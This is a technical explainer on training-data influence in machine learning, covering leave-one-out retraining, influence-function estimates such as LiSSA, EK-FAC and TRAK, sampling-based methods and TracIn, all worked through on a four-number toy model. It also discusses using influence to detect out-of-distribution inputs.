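# Training-data influence as an explanation of model predictions and as a test for out-of-distribution inputs

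## What does it mean for a training example to influence a prediction?

Training-data influence is the effect of a single training example on a machine-learning model's prediction for a particular input. Suppose an image classifier labels an antelope as a deer. Some of its training photographs pushed it towards that answer and others pushed it away, and influence measures how strongly each one did so. Researchers compute influence mainly to explain predictions and to find bad training data. A smaller line of work uses it to detect inputs that are unlike anything in the training data.

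A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large neural networks have billions of them, but a model with one parameter, θ, is enough to show how influence works. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model's prediction for each of them is θ.

The loss measures how bad the guess is on one example. Here we use half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss, using the gradient, which is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. With one parameter, the gradient is a single number, θ − x. At θ = 0, the average gradient over the four examples is −4. Multiplying it by a step size, or learning rate, of 0.5 and subtracting the result from θ gives θ = 2. Repeating this with the new gradient each time gives 3, then 3.5,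 and θ approaches 4, the mean of the data.

At θ = 4 the four gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6. Each example pulls on the parameter, and the fit is where the pulls add up to zero. Because no single gradient is zero, removing any one example moves the fit.

### Leaving one example out

That gives the most direct way to find out what an example did: train again without it. The influence of a training example x on an input z is

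loss on z after training without x − loss on z after training with x.

A positive number means the loss on z would have been higher without x, so x helped. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the same formula with the same sign. The procedure is called leave-one-out retraining.

For z = 2, the fit to all four numbers is 4 and the loss on z is ½(4 − 2)² = 2. Without the 10, the fit drops to 2 and the loss to 0, so the influence of 10 on z is 0 − 2 = −2. The negative sign means that including the 10 increased the loss on z. Without the 1, the fit rises to 5 and the loss to 4.5, so the influence of 1 is 4.5 − 2 = +2.5. The last column of the table shows each example's influence on itself.

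| Left out | New fit | Loss on z = 2 | Influence on z = 2 | Influence on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | +2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 3.56 | +1.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 2.72 | +0.72 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 14 |

Influence measures how a training example changed the fit, not how closely it resembles z. In the table, the 1 helps z more than the 2 does, even though the 2 is an exact copy of z. This is because the 10 pulls the fit too high, and the 1 pulls it back down more strongly than the 2 does.

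Papers use different sign conventions for influence, which makes their scores harder to compare. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compute how the loss on z changes when x gets slightly more weight in training. A helpful example lowers the loss, so its score is negative. Multiplying the score by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, gives an estimate of the difference defined above. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, keep the sign of Koh and Liang's original score, so a positive score marks a harmful example. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) subtracts the value with x from the value without x, as in the definition above, but uses a performance metric instead of the loss. If higher values of that metric are better, a positive score means that removing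 x would have improved the robot's performance.

The vocabulary also varies. An example with positive influence on z is a proponent of z, and one with negative influence is an opponent. In the table, examples 1, 2 and 3 are proponents of z = 2, and 10 is an opponent. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced these terms in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* because they wanted something more neutral than Koh and Liang's "helpful" and "harmful". "Helpful" is an awkward word for an example that moves a model towards a wrong label.

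A third pair of names, excitatory and inhibitory, comes from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018). Yeh and colleagues explain the score that the model gives to a class, whereas Pruthi and colleagues explain the loss. The two sets of labels agree when the input is correctly classified but reverse when it is misclassified, as Pruthi and colleagues point out. In the earlier example of an antelope misclassified as a deer, which Yeh and colleagues examine, a training photo that raised the "deer" score is excitatory for the prediction. It is also an opponent, because it raised the loss measured against the true label, antelope. A similar confusion can arise with *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), where a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's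 confidence in its prediction, whether or not that prediction is right.

### The influence of an example on itself

The definition allows z to be a training example, including x itself. Self-influence is the influence of an example on the loss on that same example. For the 10, the loss is 18 with it in the training data and 32 without it, so its self-influence is 14. For the 3, the two losses are 0.5 and about 0.89, so its self-influence is about 0.39. The outlier has by far the highest self-influence because nothing else in the data would lead a model to predict a value near 10. If the 1, 2 or 3 is removed, the other two help keep the prediction close to it.

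Hammoudeh and Lowd call the same quantity memorization. A model that does well on an example only because that example was in the training data has, in a sense, memorized it. Pruthi and colleagues expect mislabelled examples to be strong proponents of themselves, because they are outliers and because training on a wrong label lowers the loss on that label.

In the four-number model, self-influence carries no information beyond the loss. Removing one of the four numbers multiplies its distance from the fit by 4/3 and its loss by 16/9, so its self-influence is always 7/9 of its original loss, and sorting by either gives the same order. In richer models, self-influence is not a fixed multiple of the loss, which statisticians knew decades before anyone applied the idea to neural networks.

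### Where the idea comes from

The theory began in robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. Frank Hampel introduced the influence function there and set it out in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), essentially as the first derivative of an estimate with respect to the data. Hans Künsch, in the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2018) of Hampel, describes it as the approximate effect on an estimate of inserting, deleting or modifying a single observation. People in the field worried that a single observation could move an estimate such as the mean by any amount. For example, if four numbers have a mean of 4 and one of them is 10, changing the 10 to 1,000 raises the mean to 251.5.

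Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measures a data point's influence by how far the estimated coefficients move, relative to their uncertainty, when the regression is refit without that point. For linear regression, an exact formula gives this measure from the full fit alone. The formula takes the point's distance from the fitted line in standard errors, squares it, multiplies it by a ratio that grows with the point's weight in determining the fit, and divides by the number of coefficients.

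Cook's first example shows why the second factor matters. The data relate US employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The model fits 1956 worst, with an error of 1.83 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for 1951. But the weight ratio for 1951 is more than three times that for 1956, and deleting 1951 moves the coefficients much further. Cook's measure is 0.61 for 1951 and 0.23 for 1956. In the four-number model every example has equal weight, so loss and self-influence had to rank the examples in the same order.

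Cook also shows that deleting a point causes the largest change in fitted value, relative to its uncertainty, at the point itself. This is a decent reason to use self-influence as a summary of how much an example matters. Cook and Weisberg (1980) extend the analysis to groups of cases in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, and warn that a fitted model may reflect the quirks of a few cases better than the overall pattern.

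Koh and Liang applied these ideas to neural networks in 2017. Cook had mostly looked at changes in the coefficients, which are meaningful in a regression but mean very little in a network with millions of them. Koh and Liang instead estimated how the change in the parameters affects the loss on one chosen test input, which made influence a tool for explaining individual predictions. Their estimate uses gradients and second derivatives at the trained parameters and requires no retraining. In machine learning, "influence function" usually means an estimate of this kind.

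### What leave-one-out costs, and what it misses

Researchers estimate influence because measuring it directly for every example takes n + 1 training runs. Neural network training also varies randomly with the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different losses on z. This variation can easily hide the effect of removing one example. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

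Measuring the true effect of individual training examples takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up influence estimates, did this for just 50 examples on GPT2-small, a small language model, using a training set of only 1,024 sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order to reduce noise. *Under the Influence* (2026) calls it infeasible to do this for every training example at the scale of large language models.

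Another objection to leave-one-out, besides the computation it requires, is that it can miss the influence of duplicated examples. If the training data contain two copies of an example, deleting one probably changes nothing, because the other has the same effect. Leave-one-out then gives both copies an influence near zero, even though the pair matters a great deal. Pruthi and colleagues make this point in favour of their method, which adds up each example's effects during training.

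A milder form of the same problem occurs whenever examples support each other. Removing both the 1 and the 2 from the four numbers raises the fit to 6.5 and the loss on z = 2 to 10.1. Their joint influence is therefore about 8.1, although their separate influences add up to only 4.1. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this is common for groups of related examples, so a list of single-example influences can understate how much a prediction depends on a cluster of similar data.

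### Models without labels

Unlike a classifier, which learns to predict labels, a generative model gets only the examples and learns a probability distribution over them, often by giving the training data high likelihood. Its loss on x is then the negative logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that it assigns to x. The four-number model fits this description if θ is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The negative log-likelihood of x is then ½(θ − x)² plus a constant, which cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. Generative models of images are far more complex. Normalising flows turn random noise into images through a chain of reversible steps and give exact likelihoods, while diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image a little at a time.

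*Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies influence in the variational autoencoder, or VAE, a generative model with two networks. The encoder takes an input and produces a distribution over short codes, given as a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The decoder is trained to rebuild the input from a code drawn from that distribution. The loss has two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty for code distributions that differ from a standard bell curve. The penalty keeps the codes in a known region, so that decoding a random code from that region gives a plausible new example. Kong and Chaudhuri define influence on this loss exactly as above, as the loss when the training example is left out minus the loss when it is included. A proponent of z is then a training example that made z more likely, or at least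 lowered its loss.

### Inputs from somewhere else

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. For example, a handwritten digit is OOD for a model trained on photographs of clothing. An anomaly is an OOD input that a detector should flag. An input can be odd without being OOD. The 10 in the four-number data is odd, but it is part of the training data and the model has adjusted to it. Similarly, a strange-looking shoe is still clothing. A detector doesn't have information about where an input came from, so it computes a score for each input and flags those above a threshold. For a generative model, the obvious method is to give inputs with low likelihood a high score, but this fails badly on some pairs of image datasets.

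The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies score 3 and 9. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than anomalies.

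A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one input in a thousand is an anomaly, a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs produces about 50 false alarms for every anomaly.

### Explaining a prediction and flagging an input

Explaining the prediction for a fixed input z means ranking the training examples by their influence on it, from the strongest proponents to the strongest opponents. A test for out-of-distribution inputs instead requires a single score for each input that is higher for more unusual inputs, and there is more than one way to define that score.

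Self-influence scores examples that are already in the training data, so it suits data cleaning, where people can sort the data by self-influence and inspect the highest-scoring examples. A new input has no self-influence in the leave-one-out sense, because it was never in the training data. A detector can instead measure the influence of the training examples on the new input and summarize it as one number, such as the largest value. It can also use the gradient norm, the length of the gradient of the input's own loss, which doesn't require comparing the input with any training example.

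On the four-number model, the new input 20 has a gradient norm of 16, against 2 for the input 2, so a gradient-norm score would flag it. The 10 is its one proponent, with an influence of +34, and the 1, 2 and 3 are opponents at −15.5, −10.4 and −5.3. This is sensible as an explanation, since the 10 pulled the fit up towards 20. Each of these influences is several times larger in size than the same example's influence on z = 2. That may be surprising when influence is used as a detector, because one might expect a foreign input to be only weakly influenced by the training data. The toy model exaggerates the effect, since squared error grows without limit as an input moves away, but it still shows that weak influence does not follow from the definition.

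The two uses also call for different evidence. An explanation has to be roughly right about how retraining on different data would change the prediction, and the examples it picks out have to help a person understand the prediction. A detector only has to rank anomalies above normal inputs, which it could do even if its estimates of the effect of retraining were very inaccurate. Perfectly accurate influence estimates could still separate anomalies from normal inputs no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

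## How is influence estimated from the finished model?

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training example x without retraining the model. It uses a derivative to measure how fast the best-fitting parameters change when x's weight in the training loss changes very slightly. Extrapolating linearly from that rate to a weight of zero gives the estimated effect of deleting x.

### Deriving the formula

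Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it, and write g(x) for the gradient of the loss on x at θ̂. Give x a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

R(θ) + ε · loss(x, θ).

The minimum shifts to a new point θ(ε), where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇loss(x, θ(ε)) = 0.

The left-hand side is zero for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε must be zero as well. At ε = 0, the chain rule gives

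H · dθ/dε + g(x) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(x).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction of parameter space.

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the original average, so removing x means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g(x). For a small move, the loss on z changes by the dot product of g(z) with that move:

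influence of x on z ≈ (1/n) g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x).

The formula includes the inverse Hessian because some parameter changes raise the loss on the rest of the training data more than others. Suppose a model has two parameters, the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and g(x) is (1, 1). Then H⁻¹ g(x) is (0.1, 10). The example's gradient is the same for both parameters, but the second moves 100 times as much because changing it has little effect on the loss on the other examples.

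Koh and Liang show that leaving out H⁻¹ can produce the wrong answer. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so in this model the gradients of two 7s always have a positive dot product. A plain dot product of gradients therefore makes every training 7 look helpful for recognising a test 7. Including H⁻¹ shows that many of them are harmful.

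The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, curves upward in every direction, and has a single minimum. Without the last two properties, H may have no inverse and the minimum may be able to move to several places. The derivation also assumes that training reached the minimum, because it starts from a gradient of zero. Finally, it assumes that removing x is a small change, so that the parameters move in proportion to the change in x's weight and the loss on z changes in proportion to that movement.

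Neural networks violate most of these assumptions, though some violations do less damage than expected. If training stopped early, the remaining gradient would keep moving the parameters even if x were not reweighted. Koh and Liang show that this movement is, to first order, the same for every x, so it doesn't affect comparisons between examples. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) don't assume a single minimum. They start from unrolling, which differentiates through the steps of training and takes more computation than influence functions, and prove that its result approaches the influence-function formula as training goes on. The proof requires, among other conditions, shrinking step sizes and convergence to a local minimum, and it leaves out any movement in directions where the loss is flat.

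### The estimate on four numbers

For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the fitted θ is 4 and n is 4. Each loss ½(θ − x)² has a second derivative of 1, so H is also 1. The estimate is therefore the product of two gradients divided by 4. For the effect of the 10 on z = 2, this gives 2 × (−6) / 4 = −3.

| Example | Gradient | Influence on z = 2: estimate | Influence on z = 2: retraining | Self-influence: estimate | Self-influence: retraining |
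|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1.5 | +2.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | +1.56 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.72 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −6 | −3 | −2 | 9 | 14 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but their sizes are off by 31% to 50%. One of the two errors is that H still includes the curvature from the removed example. With three examples left instead of four, the parameter moves by g(x)/3, but the formula gives g(x)/4. For example, removing the 10 moves the fit by −2, while the formula gives −1.5.

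The other error comes from approximating the curved loss on z with its tangent line. The curve lies above the tangent, so the approximation underestimates the loss after a move in either direction, by half the square of the move.

For the 1, both errors make the estimate too small, each by 0.5, so it is 1.5 instead of 2.5. For the 10, the errors partly cancel. The true change is −2. A straight line with the correct move of −2 would predict a change of −4, and the short step of −1.5 reduces that to −3. The self-influence estimate for the 10 is 9 instead of 14, because the short step lowers it by 3 and the missing curvature lowers it by 2. Every self-influence estimate in the table is 9/14 of the true value, so sorting by the estimate gives the right order.

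The formula is also symmetric, so exchanging x and z doesn't change the estimate, though it can change the influence measured by retraining. Retraining gives −2 for the influence of the 10 on the 2 and about −3.8 for the influence of the 2 on the 10, while the formula gives −3 for both.

These errors are large because removing one of four examples is a drastic change. If each number appeared 100 times in the data, the actual influence of removing a single 10 on z = 2 would be −0.02996, and the formula would give −0.03. A large dataset therefore makes the "small change" assumption more accurate, but a large model causes problems with H.

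### Why nobody inverts H for a neural network

For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training examples. For a model with a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, H has a trillion entries (about 4 terabytes at four bytes each), and inverting it takes around 10¹⁸ operations.

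More computing power would not solve the whole problem, because the inverse often doesn't exist. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss is flat along such a direction, so its curvature is zero, and computing the inverse would require dividing by zero. If training stopped short of a minimum, some curvatures may be negative.

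The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that H⁻¹ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. If the second curvature in the two-parameter example were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, H⁻¹ g(x) without damping would be (0.1, 10,000), and the result would depend almost entirely on one nearly flat direction. With λ = 0.1, it would be about (0.099, 9.99). Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small image network that had not converged and whose Hessian was not positive in every direction.

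Damping in effect adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, so it changes the quantity being estimated as well as stabilising the arithmetic. When λ is very large, H has almost no effect, and the estimate reduces to the dot product of the two gradients divided by nλ. The value of λ therefore determines where the estimate falls between a full influence function and a plain comparison of gradients.

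### Solving for one input at a time

The formula requires only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector, not H⁻¹ itself. For a given z, one can compute s = H⁻¹ g(z) once. The influence of each training example is then the dot product of s with that example's gradient, divided by n.

Koh and Liang find s using Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Standard software can compute it for one example in about the time an ordinary gradient takes, without constructing H. One method, conjugate gradients, uses these products to search iteratively for the s that minimises ½ sᵀHs − g(z)ᵀs. Each iteration goes through the whole training set, and an exact solution takes p iterations, although far fewer usually give a good approximation.

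They found a random method faster. It is now usually known as LiSSA, short for linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm. Starting from r₀ = v, it repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁,

which converges to H⁻¹v if the curvatures lie between 0 and 1 (one rescales the loss if they don't). With a single curvature of 0.5 and v = 1, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is 1/0.5. The saving comes from replacing H at each step with the Hessian of one random training example or a small batch. This adds noise, so one averages several runs. For a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters, Koh and Liang used 10 runs of 5,000 steps.

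Small curvatures make LiSSA slow. With a curvature of 0.01, the answer should be 100, but after 100 steps the sequence has only reached about 64. Zhu and Cangelosi show that, in general, the error from stopping early shrinks by a constant factor per step, and they report that LiSSA typically needs hundreds to thousands of Hessian-vector products. LiSSA also has to start again for each new z.

### Fitting the curvature once

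Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead fit an approximate curvature matrix that is easy to invert and reuse it for every input. They first replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. The loss's curvature comes partly from the loss as a function of the network's outputs and partly from the outputs as a function of the parameters. G drops the second part, as if the network were linear near its trained parameters. For the usual losses, the remaining curvature is never negative, so adding damping makes G invertible.

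This substitution changes what the formula estimates. The damped Gauss-Newton version describes how the parameters would respond to extra weight on x if training also penalised changes to the current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function and present their estimates as approximations to it, not to leave-one-out retraining.

G is still far too large to store, but for these language models it equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. The structure of a network layer makes that average much easier to approximate. A layer that takes in M numbers and outputs P numbers has MP weights. On a single input, the gradient for these weights is a product of two short vectors, one containing the M numbers entering the layer and the other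 containing the P derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, makes two simplifications. It treats different layers as unrelated, which splits G into one block per layer. It also treats a layer's inputs as statistically independent of the derivatives coming back from its outputs. Each block then factors into an M × M matrix and a P × P matrix, and inverting the block only requires inverting these two. If M and P are both 1,000, a block of G has a trillion entries and takes around 10¹⁸ operations to invert. The two factors have a million entries each, and inverting both takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations.

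K-FAC's independence assumption is crude. Grosse and colleagues use eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but remeasures the curvature along each one from complete gradients. Damping then only adds λ to each measured curvature. They set λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. The extra storage is three times the size of the weights for a square layer, and 5.25 times for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs.

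Whether EK-FAC is more precise than LiSSA is harder to determine theoretically. LiSSA approaches the exact product if it runs long enough, while EK-FAC has a fixed error that more computation can't reduce. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that this fixed error is much smaller for large models. But their bound allows only for slight errors in EK-FAC's curvatures. It assumes that the directions are correct, although wrong directions are one of the most likely sources of error. A hybrid called ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution and refines it with LiSSA-like steps, which requires hundreds of extra updates per input.

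EK-FAC's speed advantage is clearer. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that fitting EK-FAC to a small language model took about 1.2 hours and pairwise scoring took 3.6 seconds. Arnoldi iteration, which approximates H by its directions of greatest curvature, took about 120 times as long per pair and gave poor estimates.

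Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate influence for a language model with 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest model they knew of in earlier applications had 300 million. They included only the parameters in its multilayer-perceptron layers and held the attention layers fixed. In the small-model experiment just mentioned, leaving attention out lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

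Once the curvature takes little compute to handle, the training gradients become the bottleneck. Every candidate sequence needs one, so searching a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential sequences that have little vocabulary in common with it. Their better solution was to process many queries together. They compressed each query's vector s so that hundreds fit in memory, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all of them. This let them search at least 10 million sequences.

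### Projecting the gradients

Another approach is to shrink the gradients themselves. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it from p numbers to k, where k might be about a thousand. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so the short vectors can stand in for the long ones. With φ(x) for the projected gradient of x, and Φ for the table of all projected training gradients, the score as written out in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) amounts to

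φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x) · q(x).

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is easy to invert because it is only k × k. The gradients are of the model's output score rather than its loss, and the weight q(x) corrects for this. The weight is close to zero for examples that the model already gets right with confidence, because they barely affect the parameters.

For a model with 300 million weights and k = 1,024, storing the random matrix would take over a terabyte, so TRAK generates its entries as needed and then discards them. TRAK also averages its scores over several trained models to reduce the noise between training runs, which requires more computation.

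LoGra reduces the memory and compute needed for the projection by using the same layer structure as K-FAC. It projects the M layer inputs and the P output derivatives separately before multiplying them together. For a layer with M = P = 1,000 and a target of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, a single dense projection needs a matrix with about 4 billion entries, while the two separate projections need 128,000 entries in total.

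Projected gradients are small enough to save, so each new query requires only a search through stored vectors. Storage then becomes the main resource needed. TrackStar, a refinement of TRAK, handled a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text without subsampling. Its index for a large web corpus required up to 87 terabytes.

The largest model these methods have reached by 2026 appears to be a Qwen language model with 110 billion parameters. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on it using four H200 graphics processors, after shrinking the gradients with LoGra-style projections to 64 numbers on each side. They tested speed and memory use on only 512 training sequences. They compared estimates with retraining only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so there is no evidence yet that the scores at 110 billion are accurate.

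| Method | What it uses in place of H⁻¹ | Main cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Repeated Hessian-vector products | Up to thousands of products for each query | 810 million parameters |
| EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer, with corrected curvatures | One fit of order M³ + P³ per layer, then a gradient for each training example | 52 billion |
| TRAK | A k × k matrix of projected gradients | Several trained models, and k stored numbers per training example | 8 billion (TrackStar) |
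| LoGra-style projection with EK-FAC | Curvature factors of the projected gradients | A gradient for each training example, with far less memory | 110 billion |

### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They consider a whole cloud of parameter settings around the trained ones and measure whether the losses on x and z rise and fall together across it. Each setting θ has a probability proportional to

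exp(−total training loss at θ − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²),

which favours settings that fit the data well, while the term with γ keeps them close to θ̂. Now suppose x gets slightly more weight in the total loss. Settings with a high loss on x become less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high loss on z, the average loss on z falls, which means that x helps z. The exact rate of change is minus the covariance of the two losses. Removing x takes its weight from 1 to 0, so with positive numbers meaning that x helped, the estimate is

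influence of x on z ≈ Cov(loss on x, loss on z).

To first order, this is a damped influence function. Write a nearby setting as θ̂ + δ. For small δ, the loss on x is a constant plus g(x)ᵀδ, and likewise for z, so the covariance is approximately g(z)ᵀ Cov(δ) g(x). If the training loss is roughly quadratic around θ̂, then δ follows a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is (nH + γI)⁻¹. Substituting this gives

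(1/n) g(z)ᵀ (H + (γ/n) I)⁻¹ g(x),

which is the earlier formula with damping λ = γ/n. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, rely on the same reduction when they turn the covariance into an anomaly detector.

The four-number model allows an exact check. With γ = 0, the parameter has a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1/4, and the covariance equals the influence-function estimate plus 1/32, a term that arises because both losses are curved. The influence on z = 2 is now −2.97 for the 10 and +1.53 for the 1, and the self-influence of the 10 is 9.03. These values are only slightly closer to the retraining values because the method still extrapolates linearly from the rate of change at full weight to removal. Setting γ = 1 reduces the size of the first two estimates to −2.38 and +1.22, which brings the estimate for the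 10 nearer to its retraining value but moves the estimate for the 1 farther away.

For a neural network, Kreer and colleagues draw the settings by taking small gradient steps on random batches, adding random noise and a pull back towards θ̂ at each step. They record the loss on each training example and each query at every draw, then compute the covariances. Scoring therefore needs no gradients for individual examples, and the method works with any differentiable network, while EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers. The method also gives the influence of every token on every other token in the same pass.

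Sampling requires one evaluation of the model per example for each draw. Kreer and colleagues compared 400 training sequences with 18 queries on the Pythia family of language models, using 2,000 draws. For the largest of these models, their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, which has to fit its curvature factors even when there are few examples. But on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was around five times faster. Sampling is also poorly suited to searching a whole corpus, because at 2,000 draws, the 10 million sequences that Grosse and colleagues searched would take 20 billion evaluations.

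Sampling also introduces errors, because the flat directions that leave H without an inverse make the cloud difficult to sample correctly. There is also no settled way to choose γ or the temperature, a second setting that controls how widely the samples spread. Both help define the cloud, so researchers who choose different values estimate different quantities, even with unlimited draws.

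## How is influence estimated by following the training run?

Trajectory methods use the training run to recover when an example was used and how later updates changed its effect, which the finished model's parameters don't show. The simplest is TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues based on the idea of recording how much the loss on z fell at every update that used x, then adding up the results.

### From single updates to checkpoints

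If each update uses one training example, every change in the loss on z can be attributed to a single example. The scores of all the examples therefore add up to the total fall in the loss on z over training. But measuring the scores this way requires computing the loss on z after every update, so one has to choose z before training.

A first-order expansion replaces the measured changes with gradients. Write gₜ(x) for the gradient of the loss on x at step t. An update on x with learning rate ηₜ moves the parameters by −ηₜ gₜ(x). As with influence functions, the dot product of that move with the gradient for z gives

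change in loss on z ≈ −ηₜ gₜ(z) · gₜ(x).

TracIn counts a fall in the loss as positive and sums over the steps that used x:

TracIn(x, z) = Σ ηₜ gₜ(x) · gₜ(z).

In the four-number model at θ = 4, an update on the 10 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 4.6. The loss on z = 2 rises by 1.38, from 2 to 3.38, while the formula gives a rise of 1.2. The error of 0.18 is again half the square of the move, so halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. For a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the formula's estimate and the actual change in loss at each step.

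Each training update normally uses a batch of examples. There is no obvious way to divide a measured change in loss among them, but the formula can be divided because the batch gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. Each example's term is divided by the batch size.

The sum still needs the parameters at every step. The practical version uses k saved checkpoints instead:

TracIn(x, z) ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(x) · gᵢ(z), for i = 1 to k.

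This assumes that training used each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It also evaluates the gradients at the next checkpoint, not at the step that used x. In practice the checkpoints are often much further apart. For an image classifier trained for 270 passes through the data, Pruthi and colleagues took one checkpoint every 30 passes, which leaves out most of the updates. Such scores can rank examples but give little information about the size of an effect.

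The choice of checkpoints also affects the ranking. When Pruthi and colleagues used self-influence to look for mislabelled images, they found more deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th, probably because the model learned those classes at different times. They recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. On the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one.

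The checkpoint formula also works for an x that was never in the training data. It estimates the effect x would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. When x = z, the score is a weighted sum of squared gradient norms. TracIn can therefore give even a new input a self-influence score, which leave-one-out retraining cannot do.

### What the sum leaves out

TracIn divides up the changes along one fixed path, whereas retraining without x produces a different path, so the two methods can give an influence opposite signs. In the first two steps of the run on the four numbers, θ goes from 0 to 2 to 3, with a learning rate of 0.5 and all four examples in each batch. For the training example 10 and the test example z = 2, the first step contributes (0.5/4) × (−10) × (−2) = +2.5. The second contributes nothing, because the gradient for z is zero at θ = 2. The total is positive, so TracIn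 counts the 10 as a proponent.

Two steps of training without the 10 take θ to 1 and then 1.5. The loss on z is then 0.125, compared with 0.5 when the 10 is included, so the 10 is really an opponent, with an influence of −0.375. TracIn and retraining disagree even with infinitely many tiny steps that also end at θ = 3, where TracIn gives about +0.7 and retraining still gives −0.375. The 10 pulled θ up towards 2, but the other examples would have brought it most of the way without overshooting.

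TracIn also ignores how later updates change the effect of an early one. In this model, every later step halves the displacement that an example caused, though in a neural network later steps can also amplify it. Once θ has settled at 4, each further step adds −1.5 to the 10's score, so the score grows more negative for as long as training continues, although the fitted model no longer changes. Pruthi and colleagues expect late checkpoints to add little because the gradients there are tiny, but they are tiny only if the network fits nearly all of its data.

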